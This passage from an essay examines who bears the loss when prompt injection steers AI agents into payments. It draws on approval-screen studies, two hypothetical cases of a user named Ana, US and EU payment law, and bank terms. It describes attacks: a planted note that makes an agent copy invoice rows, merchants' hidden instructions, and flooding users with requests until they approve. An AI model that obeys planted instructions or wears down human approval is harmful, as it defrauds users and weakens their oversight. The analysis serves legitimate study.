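Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested approval screens on 80 volunteers. In one example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some supplier invoices. A planted note makes the agent copy the full invoice rows into report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so even an exact description of this step looks harmless.

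Each volunteer used one of four screens and made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original limits and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
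| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in one sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice example, the last screen includes a sentence explaining that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The volunteer must judge whether that breaks the user's limits. The improvement over the full log is uncertain because, after adjustment, the true difference could range from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. The gap between the first and last screens is much larger, but even with the best screen, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests.

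These figures also give an idea of how much an approval is worth as evidence. Suppose that 10% of an agent's requests are unsafe (an invented figure). With the short description, 6.3% of the approved requests would still be unsafe, since

(0.1 × 0.55) / (0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.917) = 0.063.

With the best screen, the figure would be 3.0%. Knowing that a customer approved a payment should therefore make a bank somewhat more confident in it. How much more depends on what the customer's screen showed.

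The volunteers knew that their task was to review requests, and 12 decisions are far fewer than everyday users of agents make. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so this rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a plainly dangerous command, which only 13.6% of the testers refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had no projects of their own at stake, which may have made them less careful than real users.

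Other studies had similar results. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 3 of 16 participants said they read permission requests carefully, and 13 said they used the "Always Allow" button just to dismiss the requests. Participants in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) approved 40.3% of the overreaching actions that an agent asked them about. Another group set four rules in advance. In the first randomised sample, these rules and later prompts together blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than asking about each action.

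An attacker can exploit this fatigue by having the agent send requests until the user gives in. ASU allows only one open request per session and locks the agent out after three refusals. With a simulated user who sometimes overlooks details, flooding still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time, down from 100% without the limits.

Anthropic's answer is to ask users for approval less often. A classifier now checks each action by default, and it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. Anthropic was making the case for its own product, but the gap between 89% and 13.6% is very large. The change makes attribution harder, because an action that the classifier lets through carries no approval from the user. Users do still engage with some questions. They reject 39% of the plans that the coding agent presents, perhaps because a plan concerns what they want, while a permission request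 concerns how the agent will do it.

### Does approval make the user the source of the decision?

In case A, an accurate card would show Ana a second payment of 480 euros, to account X. She never asked for it, so if she reads the card she should refuse. If she approves it out of habit, the bank receives an order signed with her key, although the stranger chose every detail.

Case B is harder because Ana can read the whole card and still wrongly approve the payment. The card accurately shows a payment of 480 euros to account X, and 480 euros is the amount she expected to pay. If she looks for the account number in her inbox, she finds the same number in the stranger's notice that the plumber has changed banks. ASU can flag X as a first-time recipient, but it would also flag a new plumber's real account. Kodathala and colleagues exclude from their study a person who knowingly approves a harmful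 action that the card describes truthfully. Ana doesn't quite fit this description, since she knows what the action is but not that it is harmful.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, studied 303 people working with agents that an attacker had compromised. Only 8.6% noticed the deception. They suggest that people who hand over a task stop asking "Is this safe?" and start asking "Is this done?" Ana's card answers the second question correctly. The participants dealt with agents that misled them in several ways, not with an accurate card that repeated someone else's lie, so the study doesn't directly measure case B.

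Li and colleagues also found that security warnings often increased people's trust in the agent. The warnings that worked interrupted the task and were easy to check. In case B, such a warning could show the two account numbers side by side, P from the plumber's invoice and X from a later email from another sender. Ana could then ring the plumber on a phone number she already had. The software would need to keep the origin of each value, as PACT does, and show it to her before she approves. This would help her more than seeing the exact account number on its own, because few people could recognise a wrong one.

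Ana's approval changes the roles in the payment. She was already the authoriser, and if her phone signs the order, she also becomes the signer. She is also the last person who could have stopped the payment, which may matter in law. The stranger is still the source of the account number, even after she signs. The decision would be closer to her own if she had the facts she needed to refuse. To show later whether she had them, the provider would have to record the card exactly as it appeared on her phone, the source of each value on it, how long she looked at it and how many other requests she had answered that day.

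## Who bears the loss under existing law and contracts?

Once the stranger has disappeared with Ana's 480 euros, the loss falls on Ana, her bank or the company that provides her agent. Most of the rules for deciding which of them bears it are older than AI agents. Some depend on the signature and others on whether Ana let the agent use her account, but few depend on what caused the payment.

### Whose act is it?

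For contracts in the United States, the usual starting point is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that every state except New York has enacted. Under section 9, an electronic signature is attributable to a person if it was "the act of the person". Anyone relying on the signature may prove this in any way, for example by showing that a security procedure is effective. Under the drafters' official comment, what a person's software does is that person's own act, so nobody can attribute a signature to a machine. Under section 14, the parties' software can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms or knew what the software was doing.

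The drafters had simpler programs in mind, but they foresaw software that would act autonomously. In their comments, they invited courts to read the definition of "electronic agent" to include such software.

If Ana's agent orders shoes, the order is therefore almost certainly hers, even if a merchant's false claim led the agent to choose them. She may still be able to get out of it, because under section 9 the effect of a signature depends on the circumstances, the parties' agreement and other law, including fraud law. The Act matters less for cases A and B, since separate payment rules cover most bank transfers.

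The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024 and published it with a guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). It has legal force only in countries that enact it. Under Article 7, the parties to a contract can agree on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions, such as checking an agent's signature. Without such an agreement, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected.

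According to the guide, this means the person with the strongest link to the action. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. In case A the stranger benefited, but Ana deployed the agent, and attribution does not require her to have known about each thing it did. A court would probably attribute the second payment to her.

Attribution under Article 7 does not settle who is liable. McCullagh and Caelli read Article 13 of UNCITRAL's older law on electronic commerce as shifting the burden of proof to the owner of a key. According to the new guide, Article 13 does allocate risk in practice, while Article 7 only identifies the person behind a system's output.

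Article 8, which countries may leave out, does deal with risk. UNCITRAL starts from the principle that businesses bear the risk of what their automated systems do. Under Article 8, however, the other party to the contract cannot rely on an action if both of these conditions hold:

- the user could not reasonably have expected the action
- the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

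The guide applies this to interference by third parties as well as to ordinary errors. If a merchant hides an instruction in a product description to get an extra item into the cart, the merchant knows that the buyer doesn't expect the item, so the buyer could refuse it. An honest merchant who profits from an instruction that a stranger planted could probably keep the sale.

The first condition may become harder to meet as prompt injection becomes better known. AP2's own documentation assumes that nobody can prevent it, so a merchant could argue that users should expect it. Article 8 would rarely help Ana against her bank, because the bank could not tell from the order to pay X that she did not expect it.

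The European Law Institute, a private body, adopted model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts in 2025. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft of terms for contracts between businesses. The institute has not yet approved it.

### Debit payments under Regulation E

Ana pays in euros, so European law would govern her transfer. Suppose for now that she has a personal account in the United States and loses 480 dollars.

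Regulation E implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which limits how much consumers can lose through unauthorised transfers. If someone uses a lost or stolen access device, such as a card or password, a consumer who reports the loss or theft within two business days of discovering it loses at most 50 dollars. The limit rises to 500 dollars for a later report, and a consumer who doesn't report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of receiving the bank statement that shows it can lose more. If the dispute reaches court, the bank has to prove that the transfer was authorised.

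A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. However, if the consumer furnished the access device to that person, the consumer is liable for the person's transfers until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting them. Under the official commentary, this applies even if the person, such as a relative or co-worker, exceeds the authority the consumer gave.

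*Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, applies the same rule to AI agents and describes disputes between users and their banks as largely settled. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for US retail banks, is slightly more cautious, writing that consumers "may be liable" for their agents' mistakes. On this reading, Ana bears the loss in both cases because she gave her agent access to the account, and the bank does not need to find out who wrote the instruction.

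For case A, this seems less settled than Goodwin suggests. Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, and Ana's agent is neither. If she furnished her password to anyone, it was to the company that provides the agent. She could argue that the stranger initiated the second payment, using her agent as a tool, and that she never furnished the stranger with anything. The commentary treats a transfer as unauthorised when a thief obtained the access device by fraud, but the bank could reply that the stranger never obtained hers.

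Ana's position is weaker in case B because she asked for a payment and her agent had authority to make it. She resembles a customer who is tricked into sending money. Regulation E generally does not protect such customers because they initiate the transfer themselves.

The commentary's examples all involve people. *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026), a Korean news report on the American banks, cites a finding by the outlet Startup Fortune that no court or regulator appears to have tested how these rules apply to AI agents. No US government agency had publicly taken a position either.

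### Credit cards under Regulation Z

Regulation Z limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to 50 dollars. Use is unauthorised if the person using the card has no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder gets no benefit. Apparent authority depends on what the cardholder's conduct leads others to believe. If Ana appoints a shopping agent and signs a mandate for it, a shop has good reason to believe that the agent may buy things for her. Whether the agent's purchase is authorised therefore depends on the delegation, and the signature is useful mainly as evidence of that delegation.

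Cardholders have a second remedy, which doesn't depend on authority. Goodwin notes that they can dispute a purchase if they did not accept the goods or the merchant did not deliver them as agreed. The card issuer investigates and credits the cardholder's account, but in practice the merchant bears the loss.

Suppose the stranger runs a business that accepts cards, and charges Ana 480 dollars but sends her nothing. She could dispute the charge on that ground, without having to prove that an email misled her agent. A victim of Selection Whisper, the attack in which a merchant lies about a cheaper product, would have a harder time. The expensive shoes arrive as ordered, so the buyer would have to base the dispute on the merchant's lie. Goodwin also expects some customers who simply dislike their agent's choice to present their complaint as a problem with delivery or acceptance.

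### Business payments and wires under Article 4A

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted, governs commercial payment orders. Goodwin says it also covers all wire transfers, but New York's attorney general has disputed this in a lawsuit against Citibank over wires that consumers start online.

Suppose Ana runs a building firm, and the firm's agent signs its payment orders. Under section 4A-202, an order binds the firm if the firm authorised it or the law of agency makes the firm answer for it. The order can also bind the firm without any authority if:

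- the bank and the firm agreed on a security procedure, such as checking a digital signature
- the procedure is a commercially reasonable protection against unauthorised orders
- the bank followed it in good faith.

This rule gives the signature more weight than the others considered here. In case A, the bank can show that it verified the agent's signature as agreed, and the firm then has to look for an exception.

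The firm could argue that checking only the agent's signature is not commercially reasonable when outsiders' text can steer the agent. A court would consider the firm's circumstances, the alternatives the bank offered and what similar banks and customers use. But the signature check would count as reasonable if the bank had offered an approval screen on a separate phone, and the firm had refused it and agreed in writing to be bound by orders checked only by signature.

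The other exception, in section 4A-203, depends directly on the cause of the payment. The firm escapes liability if it proves that the order was not caused, directly or indirectly, by:

- anyone the firm had entrusted with payment orders or the security procedure
- anyone who had gained access to the firm's transmitting facilities
- anyone who had obtained information that helped to breach the procedure from a source the firm controlled.

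It doesn't matter whether the firm was at fault. A trace from the payment to the stranger's email would show that an outsider caused the order, but that alone would not shift the loss to the bank. A court would have to decide whether sending text to an agent that can sign payments amounts to gaining access to the firm's transmitting facilities. If so, the firm bears the loss; otherwise the bank does, unless someone else on the list helped to cause the order. The wording fits dishonest employees and stolen codes more easily than an email that the firm's own software acted on.

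Case B is simpler because the firm authorised its agent to pay the plumber's invoice, so the bank may not need to rely on the security procedure. If the order contains the plumber's name and the stranger's account number, section 4A-207 generally lets the receiving bank rely on the number, unless it knows that the name and number don't match.

### Authorised payments in the European Union

Ana's transfer comes under the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2). Under Article 64, a payment is authorised only if the payer has consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. In case A, Ana wanted one payment and never consented to the second. The bank could argue that she had agreed to treat her agent's signature as her consent. The result would then depend on the wording of their contract and how a national court read it.

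A signature proves less under the directive than under Article 4A. The bank must show that it authenticated the payment and recorded it accurately. Under Article 72 of the directive, the bank's record that someone used the customer's payment instrument is not necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorised the payment. If the payment was unauthorised, the bank must normally refund it by the end of the next business day. Ana could have to bear up to 50 euros of the loss if someone misused her payment instrument, or all of it if she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. The directive does not settle whether giving one agent access to both an inbox and a bank account is gross negligence.

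In case B, Ana did order a payment, but to the wrong account. Under Article 88, a bank that follows the account number on the order has carried it out correctly, though it must make reasonable efforts to recover the money.

A newer rule may help Ana. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the payee's name with the account number before they send a credit transfer in euros, and warn the payer if the two don't match. If the order names the plumber and X belongs to the stranger, the bank should send a warning. But the warning may go to the agent, and the stranger could already have explained the mismatch in the email, perhaps by claiming that the plumber now uses an accountant's account. If the bank skips the check and the money goes to the wrong person, it may have to refund Ana.

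The EU plans to replace these rules with a Payment Services Regulation, on which the Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement in November 2025. The Parliament said when announcing the deal that a payment a fraudster initiates or changes would count as unauthorised. The decision might then depend partly on what caused Ana's payment. A court would still have to determine whether someone who writes to an agent "initiates" its payment in case A, or "changes" it in case B.

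The table gives the likely result under each set of rules.

| Rules | What mainly decides | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation E, personal account | Delegation: whether Ana gave the agent access | Probably Ana, though she can argue that the stranger initiated the payment | Probably Ana |
| Regulation Z, card payment to the stranger's business | Delegation, then whether Ana received what she paid for | The stranger's business, if Ana disputes the charge | The stranger's business, if Ana disputes the charge |
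| Article 4A, Ana's firm | Signature: whether the bank followed the agreed procedure | Probably the firm, unless an exception applies | The firm |
| PSD2, Ana's actual account | Consent in the agreed form | The bank, unless the contract treats the agent's signature as Ana's consent | Probably Ana, unless the bank failed to check the payee's name |

### What US banks told their customers

Banks have acted before courts have settled these questions. In October 2026, several of the largest US banks announced that they would keep outside agents from moving customers' money. In November, some changed their contracts to cover customers who use agents anyway.

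| Company | Position |
|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Blocks outside agents from client accounts while it builds its own protective tools |
| Bank of America | Limits agents' access to consumer deposits; warned customers on 27 October not to share passwords with AI assistants |
| Charles Schwab | Does not let outside agents move money |
| Citi | Does not let outside agents log in or make transactions; since November, treats whatever an agent does as authorised by the customer |
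| Wells Fargo | Since 24 November, may treat an agent's requests as the customer's own, and may block agents |
| PNC | Changed its terms on 18 November and does not accept responsibility for what outside agents do |
| Citizens | Warned customers by email in November that they are responsible for everything an AI assistant does |

*Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the October bans still let authorised connectors read balances. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Bank of America will keep its limits while it works out who is ultimately liable for payments that an AI authorises. The bank wants a person to approve money leaving an account. Albu also reports that regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions and that officials think the law on authority and liability may need clarifying.

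Besides security, the banks are concerned that agents could move customers' idle money into accounts that pay more interest. Albu cites an estimate by the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn nothing. Paying 3% on that money would cost them $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined annual earnings.

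Citi (2026) added section H, on outside agents, to its online user agreement. The section cautions customers against using such agents. If a customer uses one anyway, Citi will consider "any access and actions taken by the agent as authorized by ...". Citi applies the same rule to anyone who uses login details that the customer gave to an agent and that were then "further shared, leaked, or otherwise distributed". If a hacker stole a password from a customer's agent, Citi would therefore treat the hacker's actions as authorised by the customer. Section H doesn't apply to AI tools that Citi itself provides.

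Citi also accepts no duty to investigate, even if an agent's actions conflict with the customer's own prompts. Under these terms, Ana would bear the loss in both case A and case B. Even a perfect trace to the stranger's email, or a program proving that the second payment was never part of her request, would not change the result under section H. Such evidence might still help her against the agent's provider.

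Section I of the agreement would also make case B harder for her. Citi may treat any instruction given with her login details as if she had signed it in writing, and its records are conclusive unless substantial evidence contradicts them. This resembles the shift in the burden of proof that McCullagh and Caelli objected to. Citi states that its security procedures are "not intended to detect errors in the content of your instructions". If a payee's name and account number don't match, the receiving bank may rely on the number.

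Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) uses milder wording, saying that requests through an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". But Startup Fortune, whose account 송 relays, found that the full terms count AI agents among the customer's representatives and make the customer responsible for representatives' transactions, including unwanted or unintended ones. This extends an existing rule to AI agents. Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026), in force from May, already made customers responsible for human representatives' transactions, "including those you did not want or intend".

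### Can a contract make a hacker's transfer authorised?

Consumers cannot sign away their rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. Citi's terms make the customer responsible for an agent that exceeds its authority "except as otherwise permitted under applicable law". The sentence on leaked login details has no such exception, but omitting it does not exempt the bank from the Act.

If Ana's agent exceeds its authority, section H probably adds little, because Regulation E already seems to put that loss on her. But if a thief steals her password from the agent's provider and logs in to her account directly, the transfer looks unauthorised under Regulation E, whatever Citi's agreement calls it, because Ana never furnished the password to the thief. Carelessness on her part would not change this. Under the official commentary, a bank cannot increase a consumer's liability even if they wrote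 their PIN on their card.

Defining the use of a stolen password as the customer's instruction is a considerable claim for a contract to make, according to Startup Fortune. Nobody yet knows whether the clause would survive a dispute, and a court may not decide for some time. Wells Fargo's May agreement, for example, requires binding arbitration for most disputes and requires customers to waive class actions. Arbitrators' decisions are usually private and do not bind courts.

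### Card networks and agent providers

Visa and Mastercard have issued rules or guidance for purchases by agents. According to Goodwin, Visa requires companies that let users pay through agents to register with the network, verify and authenticate the user's instruction, enforce limits that match what the user delegated, and keep detailed records of each transaction.

AP2's signed mandates could supply part of this record, but they would not show whether a merchant's text had influenced the agent's choice. A purchase caused by injected instructions could therefore meet every requirement on Goodwin's list if it stayed within the user's limits.

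Compliance will probably protect a provider from the network's fines, but a user could still sue the provider for breach of contract or for exceeding the authority the user gave it. Goodwin considers such lawsuits the more serious risk, because the statutes contain little about disputes between users and providers. Courts would have to decide these disputes case by case under general contract and agency law, based on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist.

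Who bears the loss could depend heavily on what caused the payment. In case A, if the records show that Ana asked for one payment and a stranger's email prompted another, she has a strong argument that the agent exceeded its authority. The provider could answer that it had used reasonable defences or that its contract excluded such losses. In case B, the agent tried to do what she asked, so she would probably have to show that the provider should have checked the new account number.

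Goodwin gives an example without an attacker, in which an agent books a flight that meets all of a user's stated criteria but allows only an hour to change planes, clear customs and recheck bags. The user could argue that a usable ticket was an implied condition. Goodwin advises providers to define the agent's discretion precisely, record what the user reviewed, and ask for confirmation when a merchant or amount is unusual.

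Merchants can also bear the loss. A large merchant may be able to make the agent's provider accept the risk by contract, but a small one rarely has the bargaining power.

### When a company's own agent gets it wrong

A company that deploys an agent to deal with the public cannot expect to avoid responsibility for what the agent does. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided in February 2024, Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot wrongly told him he could claim the reduction after travelling. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the reduction, but the airline refused.

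Air Canada suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a page or a chatbot. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

In *Moffatt*, an airline's chatbot gave a wrong answer without any outsider having planted instructions. The decision supports holding companies responsible for their agents, but it is weak authority on prompt injection. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. Its finding also rested on the airline's failure to take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. If a stranger's hidden text makes a shop's agent promise a refund or send out customer records, the shop could argue that it had taken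 reasonable care. That argument would depend on which defences were available at the time and how well they worked, which the tribunal did not consider.

### The AI AGENT Act

The most direct proposal in Congress on consumer agents is the AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, which Senator Mark Warner introduced on 21 July 2026. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the bill would require large online platforms to let users delegate their access to registered outside agents, on the same terms as the users themselves. The agents would enter through a separate interface, where a platform could impose security conditions and block dangerous agents.

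Agents, and in effect the companies behind them, would owe their users duties that no contract could waive. They would have to follow instructions, avoid self-dealing and foreseeable harm, exercise the care of an ordinarily prudent person, and keep auditable records in real time. The Federal Trade Commission would register providers and could remove those that broke the rules. NIST would identify or develop open standards for checking an agent's identity, its actions, and the user's consent.

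Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) listed personal finance among the intended uses in its summary of the June draft. If the duty to admit agents extended to banks, it could conflict with the October bans.

The bill would give Ana a better claim against a careless provider in case A, because the provider could not exclude its duty of care by contract. But Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill does not address when an agent can legally bind its user, or how consumers, sellers, platforms and providers should share losses when an authenticated agent acts without authority. The firm gives prompt injection as one way such a dispute could arise.

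In July 2026 the bill was before the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, and a senator would have to reintroduce it.

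## How should responsibility be divided?

The stranger who wrote the email deserves most of the blame for Ana's loss, but she will probably never find them. Somebody else has to bear the loss, and under existing law, who that is depends on the kind of payment. To judge these rules, it helps to ask separately who is to blame, who should compensate the victim, and who must prove what happened.

### Blame, compensation and proof

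Who made a payment, who should bear the loss, and who must prove their case are separate questions. An insurer covers losses it isn't to blame for, and a party that did nothing wrong may have to prove what happened because it has the records. So if a bank with a validly signed order concludes that the payment was Ana's doing, it doesn't follow that she should bear the loss or that she must prove otherwise.

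Suppose a court assigns 80% of the blame for Ana's 480-euro loss to the stranger and 20% to the company that provides her agent. If each owes only its own share and the stranger has vanished, Ana gets only 96 euros, from the provider. Under joint and several liability, she can collect all 480 euros from the provider, which may then try to recover 384 from the stranger. The division of blame is the same, but the provider rather than Ana bears the risk that the stranger has vanished. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, suggest applying this rule to anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care.

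### Responsibility gaps and the nearest human

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a responsibility gap. Their makers and operators cannot predict what they will do, so nobody has enough control over a particular action to deserve blame for it. Shruti Rajagopalan makes a legal version of this point in a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). Corporations and other nonhuman legal persons have always acted through human officeholders, whom the authorities can find, question and replace, but an AI agent may act with no identifiable human in that position.

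In cases A and B, the stranger meant to take the money and is clearly to blame. The gap in responsibility concerns the people who can still be found. Ana did not choose the payment to X, and the provider did not know that this email would arrive.

*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) describes AI programs as agents that lack intentions but create risks. It proposes holding the people who design, host and use them to objective standards such as reasonable care, and argues that nobody should get a lighter duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one. Its examples are defamation and copyright, but the argument also applies to payments. The provider only had to know that emails can steer agents, which AP2's documentation takes for granted, and did not have to foresee the stranger's email.

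*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) goes further and proposes treating some AI conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes, without making the AI a legal person. This would add little in Ana's cases, because the stranger supplied the intention.

People may also blame the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. Ana could be in this position if her agent shows her dozens of payments and she approves the one to X.

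Nguyen and colleagues observed a similar effect among 199 Americans acting as mock jurors. Each read two of four scenarios, such as one in which an AI deleted a business's files, and divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. Of the participants who passed an attention check, 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one scenario. The researchers then told the participants that an AI cannot bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

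When the AI was excluded, the victim or the user took on some of its share in 73% of the 97 judgments that had blamed it. Often the participant simply scaled up everyone else's share in proportion, but in 27% of judgments the victim or user got more than that. For example, one participant first gave 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Without the AI, this person gave 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user. The scenarios did not involve planted instructions, so the evidence on prompt injection is indirect, but it suggests that blame placed on "the AI" will not automatically pass to the company behind it.

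*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) warns that the more independence people attribute to software, the more companies will try to limit their liability for what it does. The terms of AgentKit, Coinbase's toolkit for agents that hold cryptocurrency, already state that an agent's actions "are not acts of Coinbase". California has barred one such defence. Since January, people and companies sued there over an AI system they built, changed or used have not been able to blame the system itself for the harm, according to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026).

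### The user answers

People disagree about who should pay. When a UK survey asked about a disputed £2,000 purchase by an agent, 24% of respondents said liability would depend on the circumstances, 21% preferred shared liability, and 18% would hold the AI vendor responsible, according to Retail Gazette's *UK retailers raise severe concerns over rising agentic AI shopping risks*.

The case for holding the user responsible starts with Ana's choice to delegate. She benefits when the agent pays her bills, and she knows better than anyone how much authority it needs. If she never bore a loss, she would have little reason to set a spending limit. *AI Agents Can Move Money* (Jaupi, 2026) quotes the lawyer Chanté Eliaszadeh, who expects that whoever has control will usually be liable. Eliaszadeh thinks users will bear the first loss by default, and that those who switch off approval requests may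 take on more legal risk.

But while Ana can set a limit of 500 euros, she can't retrain the model or inspect how it reads her inbox. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that holding a person accountable deters nothing if they had no practical way to prevent the harm. *Operational Agency* (2026) adds that users' failure to intervene should not relieve a developer of liability if the developer's design keeps those users from seeing what the agent does.

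Liability for negligence also depends on what a user could have foreseen. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) predicts that users' liability will grow as the dangers of agents become better known. That seems right for a user who ignores a specific warning. It is less convincing for prompt injection in general, because Ana can know that some email might mislead an agent without knowing which one.

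The argument from choice therefore supports making Ana answer for the authority she granted, and perhaps for a small fixed share of any loss, so that she has a reason to limit it. It only weakly supports making her pay for everything an outsider does within that authority.

### The provider answers

In 1970 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, now called the least-cost avoider. That party then has a reason to prevent the accident. The table applies this to payments like Ana's, with invented figures. One user in 200 loses 480 euros each year, so the expected loss is 2.40 euros per user per year.

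| Who acts | Precaution | Yearly cost per user | Loss prevented per user | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Reads the emails behind every payment and rings each payee | €20.00 | €2.00 | −€18.00 |
| Provider | Holds payments to new account numbers and shows the user where each number came from | €0.40 | €1.80 | €1.40 |
| Bank | Warns when the payee's name and account don't match | €0.20 | €0.80 | €0.60 |

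The bank's precaution costs the least, but the provider's does the most good for the money. The provider can also build it once for all its users, whereas each user would have to check emails alone. However, someone who pays the same three suppliers every month could list the three accounts in a few minutes, and would then be the least-cost avoider instead of the provider.

Making the provider bear all the losses also has a drawback, because the bank then has no financial reason to run its check. The provider's precaution still leaves an expected loss of 60 cents per user, and the bank's check would be worth running if it prevented more than 20 cents of that.

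Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, proposes a similar test with an extra part. Many companies help design and run an agent, and Kolt would divide liability among them according to each one's ability to prevent harm and its resources to remedy it. The ability to prevent harm depends on things like access to safety test results and the power to change the design. The two criteria can point to different parties, since a small company may have built the faulty component while a large one has the money. Contracts can divide the cost between the two companies, but they don't bind Ana, so she should be able to claim from either.

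Another argument is that the provider resembles an employer. Employers are liable for the wrongs their staff commit at work, even if the employers did nothing wrong themselves. In the United States, as Nguyen and colleagues explain, the employer takes on the employee's entire share of fault. If courts treated AI agents the same way, the provider would have to take on whatever share of fault jurors chose to assign to the AI.

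But it isn't obvious who employs Ana's agent. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) summarises a proposal by the legal scholar Anat Lior to look at a party's involvement, its supervisory power and its ability to control the agent directly. Ana gives the agent its daily tasks, while the provider trains it, updates it and can switch it off. The provider is perhaps more like an agency that sends her a temporary bookkeeper. An employer's liability also mainly protects outsiders, such as a supplier whose records the agent leaks, but in cases A and B the injured person is the provider's own customer.

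Kolt warns against applying agency law too literally. If liability for an agent's wrongs depends on how closely a company controls it, the company can reduce its liability by controlling the agent less. Kolt prefers to build on another rule, which makes people liable for carelessness in selecting, training or supervising an agent.

Providers can reply that some attacks will get through whatever they do. Mick McNeil runs Deliverance AI, which sells banks software for controlling agents. He concedes in *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail* (Constantin, 2026) that "No vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection". This is a good answer to a negligence claim if the provider used reasonable defences, but a poor one to strict liability, which applies even to a careful party. The usual reason for strict liability is that a manufacturer can insure against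 the risk and spread the cost over its customers through the price. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) notes that courts usually apply strict liability to products but ask whether a service provider took reasonable care, and suggests that agents become more like services as they grow more autonomous.

Providers can also point out that a criminal came between their software and the loss. *Operational Agency* accepts that a malicious prompt may break the chain of causation, but argues that a developer who negligently built an easily exploited tool may still share liability. The defence is especially weak for prompt injection, because the purpose of the precaution is to stop malicious outsiders.

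A New York enforcement attorney on a panel reported by PYMNTS said that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions. This rule fits case A well, because Ana asked for one payment and the agent made two. It fits case B less clearly, because the agent was trying to follow its instructions but acted on a lie.

### The site or merchant that carried the text

A merchant who writes a false product description is the source of the instructions and deserves the same blame as the stranger in Ana's cases. An email service or marketplace that only carries other people's text is in a different position. It might be able to detect an attack and, unlike Ana, may know who posted it.

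*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) responds with a "downstream principle", under which whoever accepts an input is responsible for accepting it. The email service delivered a message, which Ana's agent treated as a reason to pay. The email service could not know which software would read the message or what authority it had. But the principle does not settle whether Ana or her provider is responsible, because the paper makes the agent responsible for shielding its user and the user responsible for choosing the service.

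The carrier's ability to help also depends on the attack. Hidden text that only software can read has few honest uses, so a carrier could reasonably filter it. But the false notice in case B looks like an ordinary message from a tradesman, and a carrier that had to pay for every such lie would probably block many genuine changes of account. It would be easier to defend a narrower duty to remove hidden text, mark which parts of a page come from outsiders, and keep records that identify the sender. A carrier that failed to do this could owe part of the loss.

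### Pooling the loss

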